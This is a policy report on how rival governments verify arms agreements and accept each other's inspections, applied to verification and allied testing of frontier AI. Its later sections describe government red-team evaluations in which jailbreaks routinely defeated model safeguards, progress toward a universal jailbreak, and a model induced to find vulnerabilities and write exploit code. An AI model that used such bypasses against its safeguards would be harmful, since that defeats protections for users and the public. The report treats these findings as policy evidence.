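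Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues in the Soviet leadership also came to think that the military objected to inspections more to hide disorder than to protect real secrets. When the head of the General Staff warned that inspections in Europe would reveal how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, the political members of the Politburo outvoted him.

The scanner fits the model well, since it raised B's chance of detection without exposing much else. The Politburo's change of mind fits less well, because the military facts had hardly changed but new leaders judged the same exposure to be tolerable. How severe the trade-off is therefore depends partly on who is judging it. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not show how much of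 that spending was due to the trade-off.

### When weapons resemble civilian products

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They sort technologies by two features. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. Their data cover 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

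| | Few, specialised uses | Wide use in the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement (2 cases) | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Agreements rely on outside monitoring or tightly limited inspections (16 cases) |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material. Inspections must be intrusive, but governments can tolerate them (6 cases) | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970. The "dead zone" (5 cases) |

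A technology can move into the dead zone, as satellites did. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the United States was confident that it could tell Soviet scientific satellites from bombs. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. By then armies and businesses also depended on satellites, so inspecting them would have revealed a great deal. Three rounds of talks ended without an agreement. The only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

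Vaynman and Volpe's theory also explains one of Coe and Vaynman's cases differently. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections, and the talks failed. In 1972 the SALT I agreement limited missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which could count silos and submarines. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but military missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The two explanations are compatible. A simpler explanation is that a freeze in 1964 would have locked in an American lead, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote to their appendix.

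Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because the same software can serve civilian and military purposes and will be widespread in both sectors. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from data that exclude technologies that only enhance other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much of military AI is of this kind. Their argument is also about finished AI systems, whereas the data centres that train frontier models are large and may be easier to monitor. For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest agreements about behaviour rather than possession. Observers can often see how a government uses a weapon even if they could not have found the weapon itself, though only after the damage is done.

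### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so both sides accepted some inspections in principle. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that this gap mattered, though the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

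Suppose seismographs pick up 20 ambiguous events in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors always recognise a test if they visit the right place. If they choose sites at random, three inspections give them a 15 per cent chance of finding the test (3 in 20), and seven give them a 35 per cent chance (7 in 20). They would have to inspect all 20 sites to be certain of finding it.

These odds improve if a country tests more than once, as it may need to when developing a new warhead. If it cheats once a year for three years, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 39 per cent with three inspections a year and 73 per cent with seven. Better instruments help even more. If seismologists can rule out 15 of the 20 events as earthquakes, three inspections have a 60 per cent chance of finding a single test, and seven are more than enough to visit every remaining site.

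The Soviets saw each additional inspection as another opportunity for espionage. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

Seismologists could show that three inspections gave a 15 per cent chance of detection, but they couldn't tell either government whether that was adequate or whether seven were needed. The answer depended on how much harm one undetected test would do, how much a small risk of exposure would deter the other side, and what a country would lose by having no treaty. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, therefore treats adequacy as a political judgement that technical evidence can narrow but not settle.

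Opponents of a treaty can exploit uncertainty about how easy it would be to cheat. In the nuclear test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was sound, but nobody knew how easily a cheater could build such a cavity or what other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught.

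Coe and Vaynman think that domestic politics matters mainly because of the trade-off between verification and security. If inspections carried no security risk, they argue, governments could accept as many as the most suspicious politicians demanded. This argument holds for sceptics who would vote for the treaty if it had enough inspections, but not for people who oppose any limit on their own country's weapons, because they can always ask for more. Both kinds of opponent use the same technical arguments, so a negotiator can't easily tell whether another concession on verification would win any votes.

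### Why agreements come when they do

Rivalry and the trade-off alone don't easily explain why two hostile governments sign a treaty in one year and not in another. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country can make agreements more likely by making its rivals less sure what it wants. A government that is 90 per cent certain its rival will cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a new leader takes power in the rival country and the estimate falls towards 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with strong monitoring in case the old view was right. Vaynman calls this "risking". Upheaval in a friendly country has a milder effect, which she calls "hedging", in which governments write down their informal understandings and add a light exchange of information.

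The INF Treaty is again the example. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and therefore how much verification the treaty should include. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's political troubles meant for American policy. The two leaders signed the treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped them reach agreement.

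Her argument implies that a government need not wait until it knows a rival has reformed. But political change can also end agreements. The United States left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to make observation flights over each other's territory, under a president more sceptical of them than his predecessor.

### Agreements that held with little verification

Some agreements have worked without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe found eight cases of limits on weapons with no cooperative monitoring, including the naval treaties. In most of these, the parties could still check each other. Battleships and the Soviet satellites of 1967, for example, were easy to see from outside. These are closed deals, in which a government does its own checking without needing permission.

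New START after 2023 supports the objection better. Russia seems to have stayed within the limits, or very close to them, for three years without inspections. But it had already declared its forces in detail, American satellites could still count its launchers, and the United States could have loaded more warheads onto its own missiles if Russia had done the same. Russia had little to gain from a small violation and could expect the United States to respond to a large one. An agreement can survive with weak verification when the temptation to cheat is low, as Coe and Vaynman's inequality also implies.

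The history of nuclear agreements offers some evidence that strong verification works. Baker finds no known major failures of the strongest systems, but weaker ones missed serious violations. Before 1991, for instance, international inspectors focused on the nuclear sites that governments had declared and missed Iraq's secret ones. The strongest systems may also have missed violations that remain undetected.

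The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when cheating is tempting and hard to detect. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Even after that programme came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections under the convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite in their appendix.

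## Have rivals ever accepted each other's inspections or certificates?

Rivals have sometimes accepted each other's inspections or certificates, but nearly always after outsiders had checked the underlying work on site. The six cases below range from cooked chicken to enriched uranium. The inspection of Chinese company audits is the most useful case for frontier AI, because it involved the United States and China, and because China refused access for years on national security grounds before granting it.

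### American inspectors and Chinese company audits

A company that sells shares in the United States must publish accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect those firms. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits, read the working papers in which the auditors recorded what they checked, and judge whether the evidence supported the auditors' opinion. Foreign accounting firms face the same inspections if their clients trade on American exchanges.

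The board's rules let it rely partly on a foreign regulator's inspections, depending on how independent and rigorous that regulator is. China's rules required Chinese authorities to carry out most on-site inspections and foreign regulators to rely on the results, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client note *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022).

The United States refused to accept China's inspections of auditors in place of its own, and the dispute lasted nearly 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) recounts that the China Securities Regulatory Commission restricted access to audit papers in 2009, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began trial inspections in 2016, but the US audit oversight board soon decided that it was seeing too little. Auditors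 in China could not obey both governments. In 2012 the SEC charged the Chinese affiliates of the big international firms with withholding papers, and they replied that Chinese law forbade them to hand the papers over. China had some grounds for its objection, since the auditor of a state oil company may have records of its reserves, contracts and dealings with ministries.

Congress broke the deadlock in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, some months after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin disclosed that its staff had invented about $300 million in sales. Under the act, the SEC must ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government has prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections. It counted 15 affected accounting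 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, whose clients included 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion (PCAOB, 2021). The threat of a ban was credible partly because Congress had left American officials little discretion, and the PCAOB's negotiators could not offer to waive the ban in return for partial access.

In August 2022 the board, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a "Statement of Protocol". They did not publish the text, and their descriptions of it differed. American officials said that the board alone would choose which audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview anyone involved. Chinese officials said that the two sides would plan inspections together, that documents would pass through the Chinese authorities, and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022), a CSRC official said the agreement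 rested on "equivalence", by which the official meant that each regulator could inspect in the other's country. Neither side was accepting the other's system in place of its own. The United States gave up little by agreeing to reciprocity, because American companies don't normally list in mainland China.

Both sides made concessions. The Americans agreed to work from Hong Kong and to read restricted material, such as personal data, on a "view only" basis. The Chinese agreed not to redact material and gave up any say in which audits the Americans inspected.

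The board then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. From September to November 2022, more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. The team was more than twice the usual size for such inspections. They chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and gave neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities advance notice. Some of the audits they picked were of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries, which China had previously kept closed. That December, the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, and withdrew its finding against China. It credited the threat of delisting for this access, and warned that the decision was no "clean bill of health" for the accounting firms.

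In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong (PCAOB 2023). Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be right. Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46 per cent in 2023. At that rate, a random sample of eight audits would contain seven or more deficient ones only about 2 per cent of the time. But the PCAOB doesn't choose audits at random, and it said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results, so the findings don't show that Chinese auditors were unusually bad for firms new to inspection. American investors had still been relying on weak audits, and nobody in Washington could have known this without seeing the audit papers.

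Penalties followed in November 2023, when the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Most of that came from PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms, where many staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

"Complete access" still had gaps. Two weeks before the two governments signed the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could see everything in an audit file, but Davis Polk expected Chinese companies to help decide what counted as a state secret before giving information to their auditors. New listings are also moving outside the agreement's scope. In a 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, the PCAOB's acting chair said that about 70 mainland companies had gone public in the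 United States so far that year, most of them with auditors outside China.

The arrangement survived into late 2026, though with less political support in Washington. In February the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that newly appointed board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In July the board revoked the registration of a small Hong Kong firm over six audits (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board, and that the American side again refused to lower its standards for inspections in China. By then American inspectors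 were working on the mainland, which China had not allowed in 2022.

The delisting law got American inspectors in to see the papers, but it did not lead the United States to rely on Chinese inspectors. After four years of access, the board still does its own inspections.

### Observing the certification of a Chinese airliner

Aviation comes closer to real recognition. Like other countries, China has long approved Boeing aircraft after only a limited review of the FAA's work. For Chinese airliners, the FAA first had to decide whether the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) could certify them properly.

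The test case was the ARJ21, a regional jet from the state-owned manufacturer Comac. For several years, FAA staff "shadowed" the CAAC, China's aviation regulator, watching how its officials set the requirements, witnessed the tests and judged the results. The jet first flew in November 2008 and received its Chinese certificate in December 2014. The FAA did not go on to approve it for the American market. Shadowing mainly gave the FAA evidence about the regulator's competence, which it could gather without vouching for the aircraft.

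A new agreement in 2017 let each regulator use the other's findings on the design, production and airworthiness of aircraft and parts, and Chinese officials presented it as full mutual recognition. But the importing regulator still had to approve each new type of aircraft, and could decide how closely to examine it. Comac's larger C919 received its Chinese certificate in September 2022 and began carrying passengers in May 2023, without American or European approval. In 2025 the head of EASA, which was doing its own review, expected European certification to take another three to six years.

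Neither country had much leverage or much reason to hurry. Chinese state airlines would buy Comac's aircraft anyway, and the United States had little to gain from helping a competitor of Boeing. Even so, each country relies on some of the other's work. Comac's C919 uses engines that the FAA and EASA certified. China also keeps the right to disagree. It cleared the 737 MAX to fly again only in December 2021, about a year after the FAA did.

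### Cooked chicken

The US Department of Agriculture makes equivalence decisions in the strict sense, and it admits poultry only from countries whose inspection systems it has found equivalent. It first compares a country's rules with its own and audits the country's system on site. If the country passes, its inspectors can certify individual plants, but the department still checks shipments at the port and returns for further audits.

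China applied in 2004. Two years later the department agreed that Chinese plants could process chicken for the American market, but only from birds slaughtered in the United States or another approved country. This kept slaughter, one of the riskier steps, outside China. Congress then refused to fund the rule, amid worries about Chinese food safety. China complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel found in 2010 that the funding ban was not based on a scientific risk assessment. By then Congress had replaced the ban with conditions, including more audits.

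In August 2013, after new audits, the US Department of Agriculture confirmed that China's inspection of processing plants was equivalent to its own. It wanted improvements in the inspection of slaughterhouses and sent auditors back in 2015. In November 2019, it admitted cooked products from birds slaughtered in China, and China lifted a ban on American poultry the same month. The two governments had linked Chinese chicken exports to Chinese purchases of American beef in 2017, so both trade bargaining and the audits affected the timing. Settling the equivalence of inspections took 15 years, even though the product is fully cooked before it leaves China.

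China has also relied on American meat inspectors. In the January 2020 trade deal, it promised to accept meat from plants inspected by the US Department of Agriculture. But in March 2025, during a tariff dispute, it let the registrations of hundreds of American beef plants lapse. A government can withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to what the inspectors found, so it is risky for a company to depend on a rival country's recognition, even if the inspections are good.

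### Laboratories that accept each other's test reports

Chinese and American accreditation bodies routinely accept each other's work. An accreditation body assesses whether laboratories can do particular tests competently, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up a mutual recognition arrangement in 2000 so that accreditations would be accepted across borders. At the start of 2026, ILAC merged with its counterpart for certification bodies to form Global Accreditation Cooperation, which took over the arrangement.

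The members check each other through peer evaluation. A team from several other accreditation bodies visits the candidate, reads its files and watches its assessors assess a laboratory. Regional groups organise most of these visits and normally repeat them every four years. China's national accreditation service takes part, as do several American bodies, including one that NIST runs. So an American accreditation body can accept a report from an accredited laboratory in Shenzhen without having sent anyone there, because other members have watched the Chinese accreditors work.

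Governments remain free to refuse the reports. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves phones, routers and other electronic devices for sale in the United States, barred laboratories owned or controlled by a "foreign adversary" from testing devices for it. The FCC estimated that laboratories in China tested about three quarters of the devices on the American market. That September it began withdrawing recognition from laboratories that it linked to the Chinese state. The FCC had already accepted evidence that these laboratories were competent, because they had needed accreditation from a body it recognised. It objected to their owners, and peer evaluation could not resolve that objection.

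### Argentina, Brazil and a joint inspectorate

Argentina and Brazil were rivals with secretive nuclear programmes, and under their military governments neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). After both returned to civilian rule, Brazil's president visited Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited a Brazilian one the next year. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug for a possible nuclear test.

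The following year the two governments promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check. Each country's inspectors inspect the other's facilities. They compare records with what they find, measure the material and apply seals. A separate agreement later in 1991 brought in the IAEA, which works alongside ABACC and shares some equipment with it but reaches its own conclusions. No diversion of material has been found.

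Even here, access had limits. Brazil kept its centrifuges behind panels, saying it was protecting the design. In 2004 the IAEA asked for a fuller view at a new plant in Resende, and Brazil refused. They agreed to let inspectors look more closely at the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, so the inspectors could account for the uranium going in and out without seeing how the machines worked.

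Argentina and Brazil were under pressure from foreign suppliers of nuclear technology, but nobody compelled them to create a joint inspectorate the way Congress compelled China over audits. Inspections began only after new civilian leaders had taken office, which is consistent with Vaynman's argument about political upheaval. The rivalry was also fairly mild, since the two countries had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. The case shows that rivals can build a joint inspectorate for a technology as dangerous as enrichment, but Argentina and Brazil already wanted to end their rivalry.

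### Euratom's inspectors and the IAEA

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already had its own nuclear inspectors when governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s. Euratom's members wanted its inspections to count as verification under the treaty. The Soviet Union objected that America's allies would in effect be inspecting themselves, and it was particularly worried about West Germany.

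The solution was an agreement that the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed in 1973. It took effect in 1977. Euratom carries out inspections and keeps accounts of nuclear material. The IAEA considers how effective that system is when it plans its own work, but it must still make independent measurements and observations. Since 1992 the two inspectorates have shared instruments and laboratory analysis and divided up routine tasks so that the IAEA could reduce its effort, but the IAEA has kept its right to inspect and draws its own conclusions.

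Moscow would not rely on inspections by Euratom, a group of American allies, but it would accept them once the IAEA, to which it also belonged, was checking the results. Euratom's inspectors and the IAEA's were not rivals, so this was not a case of one rival relying directly on another.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What was relied on | Who had access | What brought it about | Result |
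|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | The US board's own reading of Chinese audit papers | US inspectors, at first only in Hong Kong | Threat of delisting | Serious deficiencies in 7 of the first 8 audits; inspections continue |
| Airliners | Parts of the other regulator's certification work | FAA observers in China | Chinese hopes of exporting; no compulsion | No US approval of the ARJ21; separate approval for each type |
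| Cooked poultry | Chinese inspection of plants | US auditors, with checks at the port | WTO complaint and trade bargaining | Processing accepted in 2013, Chinese-slaughtered birds in 2019 |
| Laboratories | Accreditation by the other country's bodies | Peer evaluators from several members | Exporters' wish to avoid repeat tests | Routine acceptance, but the FCC now bars some laboratories |
| Argentina and Brazil | A joint inspectorate | Each other's inspectors and the IAEA | Civilian governments and pressure from suppliers | No known diversion |
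| Euratom and the IAEA | Part of Euratom's inspection work | IAEA inspectors | Soviet refusal to accept self-inspection | Less duplication; IAEA keeps its own right to inspect |

No government in these cases came to rely on a rival's work unless someone from outside had had access to it. There are exceptions elsewhere, such as China's order of ten Boeing 707s in 1972, long before it had a certification system that could have checked the FAA's work. But the 707 had been in service around the world for more than a decade, so China could judge it by its public safety record, and China had no comparable aircraft of its own. Reliance without access seems possible when the product has a long public record or the buyer has little choice.

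Leverage mattered most in the audit case, and it helped with poultry. It is effective for gaining access but does much less to make one side believe the other, and a government that gives access under threat has a strong reason to give as little as it can. That may be why some in Washington still suspect gaming even though the board has reported complete access.

Low stakes made it easier to accept chicken inspections and laboratory tests, because a mistake would usually harm a limited number of people and the importing government could stop the trade. But recognition was still not quick, and the stakes can change. The FCC had accepted tests from Chinese laboratories for years before it began to treat the choice of who tests a router as a matter of national security.

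The two nuclear cases had much higher stakes, and both involved the IAEA. A third party seems nearly necessary when being deceived could be disastrous, though two cases are weak evidence. All six cases also produced some arrangement. Many failed negotiations might also have had leverage, low stakes or a willing third party, so the table can't show that any of these makes success likely.

### How frontier AI differs

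The audit case depended on the United States being able to withhold something that Chinese companies wanted. Frontier AI has no close equivalent. Chinese developers don't need American approval to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the leading American developers don't offer their models in China. American control over advanced chips might serve as a substitute, but so far the United States has used it mainly to slow Chinese developers.

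AI models also differ from what audit and nuclear inspectors check. An audit is finished before inspectors arrive, and its papers should not change afterward, whereas a developer can change a model after a test. Nuclear inspectors track a physical quantity, and the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory that balances would not rule out a second copy elsewhere.

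"View only" access worked for audits because the most sensitive details were usually incidental to what the inspectors wanted to know. They could confirm that an auditor had checked a payroll without keeping the employees' names. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the dangerous answers are the evidence. Brazil's panels are a better precedent, because inspectors measured what went in and out of a machine they couldn't see. Doing something similar for AI would take much more infrastructure. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would need special verification hardware in data centres, plus a data centre that both sides had verified and that could run computations without exposing private information. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods based on proofs and on infrastructure as well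 as oversight. The six cases here relied almost entirely on oversight, with people reading records, taking measurements and watching other people work.

The Chinese companies whose audits the board inspects all chose to raise money in the United States, and any that found inspection too revealing could leave, as the five state-owned companies did in 2022. Their departure was tolerable because American investors no longer needed protection from a company whose shares they could not buy in New York. A government worried about a rival's AI, however, would still face the danger if the developer of the most dangerous model stayed out of the arrangement.

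## How far do allies accept each other's AI safety assessments?

No government has publicly agreed to accept another's safety assessment of a frontier AI model in place of its own, even a close ally's. British and American evaluators have tested the same models side by side, and a network of ten members compares testing methods, but neither arrangement requires anyone to rely on a foreign result. The United States and China therefore have no working example among allies to copy.

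### Two institutes, one model

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their new AI safety institutes (UK AISI and US AISI) would develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise. The institutes are government teams that evaluate models, usually by agreement with the developer. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

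The first model that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested jointly before its release was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October 2024. According to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes had access to the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They ran "separate but complementary" tests in four areas. They also ran older models through many of the same tests, and the table gives the best older model's score in brackets.

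| Area | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Similar to older models on research questions and mostly below human experts; better with specialist software | Not published |
| Hacking | 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | 36% of "apprentice" tasks, from a set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Average score of 57% for improving machine-learning models (48%) | 66% of software tasks (64%); 47% of reasoning tasks (35%) |
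| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks mostly worked | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |

The new model did slightly worse than the best older one on the American hacking challenges and better on the British ones. In the American test, the new model solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5 per cent) and the older one solved 14 (35 per cent). The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. A government that saw only the American figures would have found no sign of progress in hacking, but the British figures alone might have led it to suspect some.

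The institutes agreed much more closely about safeguards. Both teams found that jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, worked on this model. Another government could have relied on that broad conclusion fairly safely, whereas the scores depended heavily on which tasks the tester had chosen. Private tasks are useful because developers can't train their models on them, but they make the scores even harder for another government to rely on, since it can't examine the tasks unless the tester shares them.

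Neither institute left an area out because the other had covered it, so they tested jointly but relied little on each other's work. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed the same pattern when they tested OpenAI's o1 model that December, and their shared report describes the British methods and results separately. No legal decision depended on either test, since Anthropic and OpenAI could have released their models whatever the institutes found. Neither government therefore had to decide whether the other's result was good enough.

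### A network for comparing methods

The cooperation widened in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that would help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They planned to run joint tests, share results from their own evaluations where appropriate, and work towards common ways of interpreting tests, but they did not promise to accept each other's results.

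American, British and Singaporean staff had just finished a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, questions about a short text, and academic knowledge in 14 languages. NIST explained that the members knew the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them anyway because the aim was to learn how to test together. Their experts met every week to coordinate.

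Even under these conditions, small differences in method could change the scores. For instance, one tester might show the model a worked example first, or mark "12.0" wrong because the answer sheet says "12". The pilot used a downloadable model and public questions, most of which had clear right answers. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has few of these advantages, so testers have more room to disagree.

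Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, in which members tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language, and automated grading did not always match human review. The third exercise, that July, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It focused more on how to run such tests than on how well the models did. These exercises identified several reasons why two testers might get different results, but they did not measure how often two governments would disagree about whether a frontier model was dangerous, which is what a host regulator would most want to know.

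In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name describes the network's work more accurately. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network later met in Seoul and produced a best-practice document.

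The network was still active in 2026, but it was working on the science of testing rather than on recognition. It may be right to work on testing first, since common methods would remove some of the duplication that was a problem in traditional recognition agreements.

### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act provides a route to recognising foreign assessments. Before certain high-risk AI systems can go on the European market, a "notified body", normally an organisation designated by an EU member state, has to check them against the Act's requirements. Article 39 allows testing bodies in other countries to do the same work if the EU has an agreement with the country concerned. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. An American laboratory would therefore test against European rules, as under the 1998 transatlantic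 agreement.

Under the preamble of the EU AI Act, the Commission should pursue agreements that would let foreign laboratories certify AI systems for the EU market, but none appears to be in force. Even if the EU signed one, it would have little effect on frontier AI, because Article 39, which provides for these agreements, concerns high-risk systems, such as some facial recognition systems. The Act deals with general-purpose models separately. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do so. No notified body (an organization authorized to certify systems under the Act) certifies these models, so there is no certificate for a foreign laboratory to issue instead.

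A survey of 24 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, suggests that recognition is rare in AI more generally. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, had Chinese and British co-leads. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, or at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" on an indicator that combines "mutual recognition of certification" with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

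Even that figure is a poor guide to recognition, because only one of the six facts behind the indicator concerns accepting foreign certificates. That fact is whether the country's accreditation body has joined the general international arrangements, which cover laboratories of every kind. A country that hasn't joined can still count as "relatively stable" if it has taken part in a cross-border AI investigation, has ruled on a foreign AI provider, and has either a channel for cross-border complaints or rules on market access. A country that had joined and done nothing else would get the lowest of the five grades. So the indicator can't show that any of the 24 countries accepts a foreign certificate for an AI system, let alone for a frontier model. The report proposes to start with joint evaluations and "gradually explore" recognising the results.

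### The American order of June 2026

An ally without a recognition agreement can still test a foreign model itself if it has access to the model. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly take that access away.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. UK AISI was among those that spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Around the time of the launch, the head of the institute's red team said that its cybersecurity staff had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", the technology news site The Stack reported. A universal jailbreak would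 unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

Yet Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the American order to a different finding, by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both versions, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

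The order treated British and Chinese evaluators alike, although Washington had ranked countries by trust for chip exports the year before. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration would not heed the British requests. The EU had even less time with the technology. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that access days later. Chatham House also argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis.

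Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Foreign members of the Mythos programme had to wait while Anthropic worked out with the US government how to widen access.

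The government thus lifted the order based on its own interests, after tests by its own evaluators. The published accounts mention no role for allied institutes in that decision, although one of them had been studying the same safeguards.

In September, the limits on access came from the companies. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, without letting UK AISI test it first. It had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift", but Anthropic had given no public reason, and a company might also want to limit who handles a model with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week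 earlier. By 25 September, however, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) was citing reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

### Law, methods and trust

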